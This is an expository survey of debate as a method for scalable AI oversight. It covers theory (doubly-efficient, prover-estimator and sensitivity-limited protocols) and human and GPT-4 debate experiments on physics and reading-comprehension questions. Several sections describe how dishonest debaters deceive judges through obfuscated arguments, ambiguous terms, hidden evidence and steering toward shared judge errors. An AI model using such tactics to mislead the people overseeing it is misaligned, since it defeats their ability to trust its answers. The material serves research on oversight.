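*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that an opponent is still useful because the single-machine method requires a complete description of the judge's rule. Human judgement is a black box because we can ask people for a verdict on a particular case but can't write down the rule they use. The single-machine theorem doesn't hold for problems that depend on a black box. Competing debaters can still settle such problems by narrowing the dispute to a case on which the judge can ask for a verdict.

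Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed another black box for which single-machine checking fails, even on a problem that a quantum computer can solve quickly. These black boxes are artificial, and human judgement may be regular enough for careful questioning of a single adviser to work well. But the results give a theoretical reason to prefer debate to consultancy.

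### Questions too deep to settle

Some questions will be too hard for any debate of reasonable length. If the rules force the debaters to give a definite answer anyway, people can't tell unreliable answers from good ones. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance, if the debater can show that the ignorance is justified.

Suppose a debate is limited to 100 moves and the question is who would win a certain game if both sides played perfectly. Alice says that 100 moves aren't enough to find out. The debaters then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that 100 moves were enough. Otherwise Alice has proved her point. Her claim has the same alternating form as any other debate: for every move Bob makes, there is a reply that keeps the game going.

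Alice can't win just by pointing out that very long games exist. Professional Go games rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed artificial ones with more than 10⁴⁷ moves. Both players would have to cooperate to produce such a game, and Bob won't if he has a quick way to win.

In the holiday debate, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob could then win by naming an advantage of Bali that the judge doesn't think any advantage of Alaska offsets.

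The judge has to decide how readily to accept a debater's claim that a question is unanswerable. If the judge accepts it too easily, debaters will make it every time and debate will be useless. If the judge is too reluctant, debaters will give confident answers to questions they can't settle. Developers would soon notice the first problem, but the second could go undetected, because the answers would look normal and no debater could convince the judge that they were unjustified. Since Irving and colleagues consider honest ignorance "fine" and successful lies potentially disastrous, it seems better for the judge to accept claims of ignorance slightly too easily.

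### The kinship with amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, an earlier idea for training models on questions that people can't answer alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a process in which a person splits a hard question into parts, copies of the model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it to tackle slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

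One example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system. A person might ask copies of a model to compare costs, estimate how many people would use each design and look for risks. The person then decides how much each consideration matters, and the model is supposed to learn these value judgements along with the facts.

In amplification, a person would count the primes from 0 to 15 by asking how many there are in each half and adding the answers, 4 and 2. The total depends on both answers being right, and each answer depends on the counts for smaller ranges. In a debate, the judge looks only at the half that the opposing debater challenges. The complexity class PSPACE can be defined through recursion, in which each question leads to smaller ones, or through a game between two opponents. Amplification corresponds to the first definition and debate to the second.

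Christiano and colleagues say that the largest conceptual difference between amplification and debate is who answers the smaller questions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each one, while in debate, a debater already defending a position on the main question does. The independent copy gains nothing by distorting its answer to support a false conclusion, but basic amplification also has no opponent who gains by exposing a mistake.

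Debate also makes a long list easier to search. To choose the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, amplification needs a tree ten levels deep, like a knockout tournament. In a debate, Alice names one destination, Bob names a better one if he can, and the judge makes one comparison. This advantage disappears if the part of the amplified system that chooses the questions also learns through self-play to look for mistakes.

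Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small computing tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A simple program, rather than a person, split the questions into parts. The models learned almost as quickly as models trained on the correct answers. They needed the program's help only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment didn't test whether people can split real questions into useful parts, which amplification also requires.

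### How little the judge needs to read

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to examine. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read to reach the right verdict. These bits can come from the question's input or from the debate. Bits the judge doesn't read don't count, so the debate can be very long.

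Two debaters might disagree about whether a picture of 1,024 black or white pixels has an odd number of white ones. In Kovařík and Carey's feature debate, where debaters can only reveal pixels, they would have to reveal every one to settle this. Alice could instead write out a running tally, "odd" or "even", after each pixel. If her final entry is wrong, the tally must go wrong at some pixel, and Bob can point to it.

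Bob needs 10 bits to point to one of the 1,024 entries in Alice's tally. The judge reads those 10 bits plus one bit each for the entry Bob chose, the entry before it and the pixel between them, 13 bits in total. If the chosen entry doesn't follow from the previous entry and the pixel, Alice loses. If her whole tally is correct, she wins whichever entry Bob chooses.

This method, cross-examination, works for any calculation that breaks into simple steps with two inputs each. With *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. The judge can't do much better, because a judge who reads *k* bits one at a time, using each answer to choose the next, can reach fewer than 2ᵏ different bits across all possible answers. A question that depends on every one of *n* bits therefore requires at least about log₂ *n* readings, or 10 for the picture.

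Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading a fixed multiple of log₂ *n* bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a fixed hint of polynomial length for each length of question. The proof uses cross-examination on the judge's own work. After a full debate with Bob, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would have done to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error.

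For an input of a million bits, a judge needs at least 20 readings to settle a question that depends on the whole input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that about 20 would be enough however complex the problem, but their method would need 43 if checking the full debate took *n*² steps, where *n* is the number of input bits, and 63 if it took *n*³. Both numbers are still very small compared with a million. It is also hard to prove that any particular problem needs many more readings than the minimum. Proving that a problem in NP needs log₂ *n* + 6 readings would also prove that it requires circuits with at least 8*n* logic gates, and the best such bound they cite is about 5*n*.

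The theorem doesn't directly tell us how many hours a human judge would need. In the pixel example, the judge knows exactly what makes a tally entry correct, while a person checking one step of a medical argument might have to read a lot of background material. The debaters in the theorem also have unlimited computing power, and Bob has to check all of Alice's steps to find the bad one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theory predicts. They also leave open whether the result holds when the judge is a language model, since the debaters can't then write out the judge's calculation step by step.

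## Can a false argument win because nobody can find its flaw?

A false argument can win when nobody can find its flaw. In debates about physics in 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that a liar could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but neither could say where, so the judge had no specific error to examine. Theorists have since designed three sets of rules to address this problem. Each works only for some kinds of argument, and the papers that present them report no experiments with people.

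### Physics questions at OpenAI

In late 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving were looking for rules that would let people who knew little physics get correct answers from people who knew more. Their *Writeup* (2020) describes debates in which one debater argued for the right answer, another argued for a wrong one, and the judge had ten minutes to choose. The team aimed for more than 90% correct judgements because they wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage rather than a small statistical edge over a baseline.

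The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing.)

At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them or asked new ones. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. The team therefore split debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously make an argument of two to four claims, and then object to each other's claims. One disputed objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

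The short claims also let liars avoid refutation by using ambiguous terms. In a debate about floating ice, the liar wrote that the iceberg sinks lower once the air escapes, so "its displacement increases" and the water spills over. The ice alone does displace more water, because more of it is submerged, but the ice and the bubble together do not, and only their total displacement affects the water level. The liar could switch between these two meanings of "its displacement" to defend whichever claim was under attack.

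The team responded by adding cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has been argued since. In debates between people, a teammate who has read only the earlier part can stand in for the copy. A liar must either commit to one meaning or give inconsistent answers that the opponent can show the judge.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), describe further changes. Debaters had to give up a little of their score to choose the next topic, which stopped liars from returning to the same question forever. There was also a new rule for scoring probabilities. If a claim is 98% likely to be true and a liar puts it at 99.99%, the liar's figure looks better 98% of the time. The new rule deducted so much in the other 2% of cases that exaggerating no longer helped the liar.

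One dishonest strategy survived all of this. In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest debater could argue that one pipe would squirt farther by appealing to Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

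Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for a long argument that is invalid because of a few bad steps, when neither debater knows where those steps are. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Irving and others had already pointed out that debate might fail when the best moves are too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano then found that people could create such situations on purpose and, as far as the team could tell, could do so for every physics question the team was studying.

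A dishonest debater can build such an argument by picking a related claim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true. The debater then asserts both the claim and that it implies the answer. At least one of these two statements must be false, but each is about equally likely to be the false one. The debater defends each statement with another pair chosen the same way, and so on.

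### A thousand steps and one mistake

In formal logic the recipe works exactly. Let F be the false conclusion and A some statement that neither debater can settle. Alice, the liar, asserts "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Splitting each claim the same way gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

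Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is bad. Bob knows that the conclusion is false, perhaps because he has a separate argument against it, but he doesn't know which step is bad. Halving the argument ten times leads to the bad step only if Bob can tell at each split which half contains it. If he has to guess, he finds it in about one debate in 1,000, the same as if he picked a step at random. In the other debates, the judge checks a sound step and Alice wins.

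If the judge instead rejects any long argument that the opponent insists has a hidden flaw, a dishonest opponent can defeat every sound argument of this kind. Suppose all of Alice's 1,000 steps are correct, but Bob lies and says he is sure there is a mistake somewhere that he can't find. An honest Bob would say the same about the false argument. If the judge starts out thinking that the argument is as likely to be sound as flawed, checking one step and finding it correct raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.025%. After 500 different steps have passed, it is still only 67%.

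Long arguments also require great confidence in each step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, all of them are right only 37% of the time. To be 90% confident in the whole argument, a judge has to be about 99.99% confident in each step. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest physics arguments and had about 30 claims in each before they were halfway. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final claims, and they thought this was probably too much to ask.

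Sometimes the honest debater can show that a flaw in their own argument would have been easy to find. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime by using a quick test, along with a proof that the test works. To argue that it is prime, the liar picks some number X and claims that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number, a problem hard enough for encryption to rely on. The judge can probably tell which argument to trust, since the liar should have been able to find a mistake in the proof, while the honest debater could easily have failed to find a factor.

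The physics debaters had nothing so clear to point to. A reader commented under the post that the honest side could start a separate debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. The reply was that an expert may be suspicious because they have solved many similar problems and feel that this approach makes things messy. That feeling is hard to justify to a judge without the same experience.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if random checks would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be either short enough for such checks to work or robust enough that only many errors together could overturn it. They believed that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short enough nor robust enough.

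### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, requires arguments short enough to write out in full:

1. Alice gives her answer and writes out every step of the argument in a form that a person could check.
2. Bob reads all of it and points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and ignores the rest.

If step 613 of 1,000 is wrong, Bob finds it by going through the list, which takes about as much work as Alice spent writing it. According to the theorem, an honest debater needs computing time that grows only slightly faster than the number of steps in the argument, *T*, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The honest debater wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

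The theorem assumes both debaters can accurately predict how a person would judge any step. It also assumes the full argument exists in a form people could check and isn't too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why the second assumption is hard to meet. An AI's own reasoning may be short, while the version a person could follow is far too long for the AI to produce. The debaters would then have to expand only the part in dispute, and Alice could again hide a flaw in the parts nobody expands.

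The 2023 protocol deals with a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open, in which Alice simulates random coin flips and reports 100 heads in a row. They had considered letting Bob answer with a second simulation that was just as plausible at each step but supported a different decision. But a liar could use the same reply against an honest, typical result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a protocol that prevents Alice from controlling the outcome of a coin flip. Alice first states the probability of heads, say 0.5. Each debater then chooses a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, so 0.83 and 0.41 give 0.24. If the result is no higher than Alice's stated probability, the flip is heads. As long as Bob chooses his number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever Alice chooses.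 She can still misstate the probability, but Bob can then stop the debate and have the judge test her figure.

The same method handles disagreement between human judges. In one example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study and predicts that 75% of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob challenges this prediction, a group of raters looks at the study, and Alice wins if the share who say it has such a flaw is close enough to 75%.

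Small errors can still add up. If Alice shifts each of 1,000 probabilities by 0.001, the combined effect could reverse the answer. The theorem therefore requires that if no single probability is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than *K* × δ, for some fixed *K*. The judge's work then grows with *K*² but not with the length of the argument.

That work may still be enormous. In the protocol as printed, the judge takes 192 × *d*² × log 100 samples to check one disputed probability, where *d* is 150 × *K*. Even with *K* = 1, that is about 20 million human judgements, and the honest debater is guaranteed to win only 60% of debates. Proofs like this rarely use the smallest possible constants, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements.

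### Putting a probability on every claim

Prover-estimator debate, which dates from 2025, lets the debaters leave most of the argument unwritten. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version, because the original main theorem contained an error. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He says how likely each claim is to be true, and it is up to Alice to show that he is wrong:

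1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward to the extent that his estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and says whether Bob's last estimate was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob estimates how likely the smaller claims are, including how they depend on each other. If these estimates show that he was off in the direction Alice named, she gains. If they point the other way, she loses.
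4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. After a fixed number of splits, a person judges the last claim. Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's estimate was and whether she named the right direction.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses, and the stakes rise with each round.

The same 1,000 steps are split into ten parts, each part into ten pieces and each piece into ten steps. Bob says that the conclusion is false. He gives each part a 90% chance of being correct but says that exactly one is wrong, which is consistent with a false conclusion. Alice picks a part, and Bob gives each of its pieces a 99% chance. She picks a piece, and he gives each of its steps 99.9%.

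Alice picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low a probability that it is correct. She gains 0.001 if the step is correct and loses 0.999 if it is the flawed one, which happens one time in 1,000. On average she gains nothing, and Bob doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

Now suppose the conclusion is true and all 1,000 steps are correct. Bob can lie by giving exactly the same estimates, and he loses only 0.001 by doing so. The protocol can make such lies unprofitable only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has probability at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

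Ten claims that must all be true are only 10-stable, because the conclusion can be certain to be wrong even when each claim has just a 10% chance of being wrong, as in Bob's estimates above. A majority vote can be much more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, one sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The conclusion can therefore be certain to be wrong only if the favourable studies have on average at least a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

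The designers choose the largest ρ they will allow, and this sets the rewards. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the reward for agreement in step 1 is 1/4⁴, or about 0.004. Applying the rules to the 1,000-step argument gives these results:

| Situation | Alice's average reward |
|---|---|
| The conclusion is false, and both debaters say so | 0.004 |
| The conclusion is false, and Alice defends it with one hidden flaw | 0 |
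| The conclusion is true, and both debaters say so | 0.004 |
| The conclusion is true, and Bob invents one hidden flaw | 0.001 |

In the first two rows, Alice has a reason not to use an obfuscated argument. In the last two, her argument is sound but fragile, and Bob loses less by inventing a flaw than by telling the truth. To prevent this, Alice has to find a more stable argument for the same conclusion. There may not be one, so a true answer can lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety, because a false answer loses whether or not its argument is stable.

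Their theorem shows that an honest Alice who has a stable argument, and knows the answer to every smaller claim in it, earns at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1) on average against any Bob, where *d* is the number of splits. It also shows that, whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can hold her to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. So she does best by answering correctly.

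Training such a Bob could be difficult. The proof constructs his strategy with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him. The limit on how much computation he needs includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in a split. With ten claims, that factor is about a billion. Because Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend training him several times for each time they train her. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some of them.

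### Refusing fragile arguments

In 2026, Li and colleagues, including the three researchers who had found and fixed the error in the 2025 theorem, published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments:

1. Alice answers the question, splits it into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, doesn't turn these into her answer, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is to errors. If it is above an agreed limit, she loses.
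3. Otherwise, Bob picks one of the claims at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each claim a weight, so that any set of claims whose errors would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The argument's sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition, and it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. Bob also uses the weights to decide how often to pick each claim.

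For example, suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a question support her view, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support her, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Each claim gets a weight of 1/17, for a total sensitivity of about 3.9. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking a false one. If Alice had said that only 50 papers supported her, a single false claim could overturn the majority, so the sensitivity would be 50. With a limit of 4, she would lose immediately.

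If there are three rounds like the one with 66 papers, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the end is about 1 in 59. Repeating the debate about 175 times would catch a lie with 95% probability. Checking everything would mean judging 970,299 (99³) claims.

An honest Alice always wins under these rules if she has an argument below the limit. A dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*, where *d* is the number of rounds. Unlike the guarantee for prover-estimator debate, this holds for every question, and neither debater's best strategy depends on what the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same argument if it can only ask for human judgements and can't look at how people reach them. This is why they call their protocol instance-optimal.

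In the 1,000-step argument, each split into ten has a sensitivity of 10, so with a limit of 4 Alice loses in the first round, whether or not the argument is sound. Raising the limit to 10 would allow the argument, but Bob would then find the flaw only once in 1,000 debates, the same as by guessing.

In this protocol, Bob has to understand how the claims fit together, do a calculation and pick at random, but he doesn't need to know anything about the subject. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show in *How to Avoid Debate* that a judge can check a single untrusted AI, with no second debater, if its result would stay the same even when a small share of the human judgements behind it were wrong. If that share is 1%, the judge needs to spot-check on the order of 100 judgements, however many there are in total. Chen and colleagues also doubt that real debaters will be equally able or that one of them will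 be truthful.

Their method works only if the whole calculation is fixed in advance, whereas in a debate Alice can develop her argument as she goes. It also fails when a single wrong judgement would reverse the result. Still, theorists can now rule out obfuscation mainly for arguments that are robust enough for spot checks, and an opponent seems least necessary for those arguments.

### What people would have to do

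For robust arguments, the theorems remove the need for an honest debater who has unlimited computing power or can find the flaw. They don't show how many of the arguments people care about are robust. A mathematical proof isn't robust, since one bad step ruins it, but a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest doing this for the mathematical parts of a debate and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. Arguments like the physics ones at OpenAI are harder, because they were chains of informal steps that a computer couldn't check. Perhaps a physicist could support the same answers with several independent lines of reasoning, so that no single mistake would matter, but finding out would take an experiment.

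Even the original problem would benefit from more testing. In reply to a reader's question, the team said it had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in its obfuscated arguments. The arguments may have been hard to refute only for the few people who took part.

All three protocols also depend on a person judging the last claim correctly, or at least on people being right on average. In the OpenAI experiments, judges recruited online did poorly until the team started screening them. To qualify, they had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debates would still be hard for them. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps with careless mistakes but not with mistakes that most people share. A debater who knows of such a mistake can steer the argument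 towards it, and none of the three protocols prevents this.

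## Can people judge debates about material they have not seen?

People can judge such debates fairly well when the material is a short story. In two experiments, judges saw only the debaters' arguments and some quotations. They picked the right answer 84% and 88% of the time, about ten percentage points more often than after questioning a single adviser. In two earlier experiments, judges could skim the story, and the arguments did not help them. All four experiments used texts that an ordinary reader could understand, so they do not show whether people can judge reasoning that is beyond their understanding.

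### Questions left open in 2018

In the category-theory example, a judge rules on free functors without knowing what a functor is. The judge can do this because the argument has a simple form. Suppose there is only one blick, a blick has only one dorn, and a wug is the dorn of a blick. Then there is only one wug. A reader can see that without knowing what the made-up words mean, and the argument about functors works the same way.

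Irving and colleagues point out that people often use concepts in ways they can't reduce to such rules. An experienced doctor may think a patient looks seriously ill without being able to say which signs matter, so the judge has no step to check. An argument may also depend on a method of reasoning that the judge has never learned. If the answer comes from combining many pieces of evidence by the rules of probability, a debater first has to convince the judge that those rules are sound.

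One suggestion was that debaters say how confident they are in each piece of evidence. The opponent could then attack a weak piece only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. Irving and colleagues wanted experiments before relying on this, because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

The judge's opinion has to stop changing before the debate ends, or the verdict will depend on when it stops. Researchers can check this by asking for the judge's opinion after every statement. It was also unclear whether people can judge a long debate a few statements at a time.

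### People in place of AI debaters

Language models could not yet hold such debates, but Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers shouldn't wait for them and could use people as the two debaters and the judge. Designers of computer systems already ran similar tests in which a person secretly played the machine, though in these debates everyone would know the debaters were human. Irving and Askell expected training methods to change but human judges to stay much the same, so some lessons from these experiments would still apply later.

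"AI safety via debate" suggests that judging ability may have a threshold above which debate would correct a judge's mistakes and below which debaters would learn to exploit them. The paper calls this only an intuition and leaves open which side of the threshold most people are on.

Irving and Askell wanted to know how well untrained people judge debates, and whether someone who judges well in one subject also does so in others. They also asked whether training or teamwork helps, and whether researchers can identify good judges without knowing the right answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and Irving and Askell hoped a similar search might find "superjudges".

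Suitable questions are hard to find. The researchers have to know the answer, the judge must not know it, and the false answer has to be plausible. The judge needs some facts to check, but neither debater should be able to prove the whole answer within the word limit. The dishonest debater also mustn't reveal the lie by tone of voice or by taking longer to invent it. Experts know enough to debate hard questions, but many have little practice at lying about their subject.

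Irving and Askell described two informal debates on theoretical computer science. The first was about whether two complexity classes are probably equal. The judge, a layperson who hardly spoke during the debate, chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater could easily have cleared this up but didn't know what the judge was thinking.

In the second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The liar claimed that a known quantum algorithm quickly solves satisfiability problems, which include 3-SAT. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia. The honest debater quoted one saying that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 1, and argued that the liar's algorithm broke this rule. The liar replied that a later step would fix the total. The honest debater said that the rule has to hold at every moment, and then they reached the word limit. The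 judge and several people who later read the transcript all chose the honest debater. They may have followed the mathematics or just found that debater more believable.

### Judges who could skim the story

Researchers at New York University ran the first larger experiments. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words, most of them science fiction stories. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen professional writers read the texts and argued for one answer or the other in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations. They received a bonus of 50 cents for each judge they convinced of a wrong answer, but only 10 cents for each they convinced of a right one.

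The judges, 194 people recruited online, had 90 seconds per question and could look at the whole text during that time. Some saw only the text, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the text, the quotations and the arguments. For about half of the questions, accuracy was 68.0% with the text alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. Parrish and colleagues had chosen the wrong answers for the remaining questions a little differently, but the three conditions ranked in the same order.

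The quotations helped the judges, but the arguments added nothing. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after some had misled them. The writers also worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in misleading arguments.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) then added rebuttals. Ten writers attacked the existing arguments, and 16 judges, the better half of a trial group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges could still see the text and could decline to answer. With quotations alone, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. With arguments and rebuttals as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges gained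 by abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers was about the same with and without arguments.

One question was about the main concern of an alien ship. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if a passenger arrived damaged, and called this typical of bounty hunters. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

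No quotation can prove that something is missing from a story. A judge who can't search the text has to reason that the first writer would have quoted a mention of bounty hunters if there were one. The same reasoning applies in the single-pixel game, where a debater who doesn't reveal a disputed pixel in effect concedes the point. It works only if the debaters would find and use such evidence.

### Hiding the whole story

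Michael and colleagues used the same collection of questions but hid the story completely from the judges. Nineteen people, including 12 students from the university's debating team and six of the researchers, took turns as debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. The judge could ask questions, then gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

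A judge who gave the right answer probability *p* after asking for *t* more rounds scored log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would get −1. For a judge who was 90% sure, another round was worth the 0.05 penalty if it was likely to make them about 92% sure. Confident mistakes lowered the score heavily, so judges had a reason to state their real opinion.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The average score was −0.89 for debates and −1.24 for consultancies, so a judge who answered 50% at the start would have beaten the consultancy average. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. They revealed an average of 3.5% of the story, which is similar to showing six pixels of a digit with 150 inked pixels.

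An opponent helped most when one side was hiding evidence. Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Some judges tried to find it by asking for quotations from arbitrary places in the story. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage, but in 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence.

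The comparison was not fully controlled. Consultancies began about four months after debates, by which time the group's members and their experience had changed. After the researchers adjusted for differences between judges, the advantage of debate was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049). They did not find obfuscated arguments to be a serious problem, whereas the OpenAI team did with its physics questions. That may be because a dispute about a story usually depends on a passage that a debater can quote.

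The experiment also gave some support to the idea of superjudges. The two best judges decided 36 debates between them and were right every time, although picking the best after the fact makes them look better than they probably are.

### AI models as debaters

Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 argue before human judges. The judges' accuracy was 78% in 87 debates and 80% in 76 consultancies, so there was no sign that an opponent helped. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. In consultancies, they were more accurate when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

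Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues got a better result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. Another copy, without access to the story, picked the version it rated most persuasive. Each debate had three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants could write twice as much, so judges read about the same amount in both formats.

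The researchers started with 30 judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, without looking at whether the verdicts were right. This is the sort of filter Irving and Askell had asked for, since it would also work on questions with no known answer.

On 47 questions, the judges were right after 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. When judges saw only a question and its two answers, they were right 60% of the time, but this was on a separate set of 24 questions. Debate also beat consultancy in each earlier trial that compared the two, and accuracy after debates was always between 86% and 92%.

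The judges' confidence helped show which verdicts to trust. In Khan and colleagues' debates where the judge asked no questions, discarding every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% sure left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. Combining six judges' verdicts on each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%. Confident verdicts from Michael's judges were less reliable, and those given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time.

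More persuasive debaters also seemed to help. When the researchers replaced GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.1, human judges became less accurate after debates. The questions were different, which may explain part of the drop. The two weaker models led to very similar human accuracy, although AI judges had rated Claude 2.1 as much more persuasive than GPT-3.5. People and models may therefore find different arguments convincing. (With AI judges, too, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants did.)

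The table puts the experiments side by side. The figures for the two-turn experiment come from the payment scheme that encouraged abstaining less.

| Experiment | Who debated | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy in the comparison condition | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Paid writers | 90 seconds | 73.3% with quotations only (half of the questions) | 71.7% |
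| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Paid writers | Up to 5 minutes | 74.8% with quotations only | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Students and researchers | Quotations only | 74% with consultancy | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Quotations only | 80% with consultancy | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Quotations only | 78% with consultancy | 88% |

### Why the results differ

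These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations from both sides and a chance to skim the story. The later experiments tested whether two opposed advisers are better than one who may be lying. Neither of the later experiments showed human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments.

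Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo as a judge with quotations, arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. Written arguments helped the liar more than the honest debater, which fits what Parrish and colleagues found with people. Much of the benefit of debate on these questions may come from having each side choose evidence, which is all the players in the MNIST game could do.

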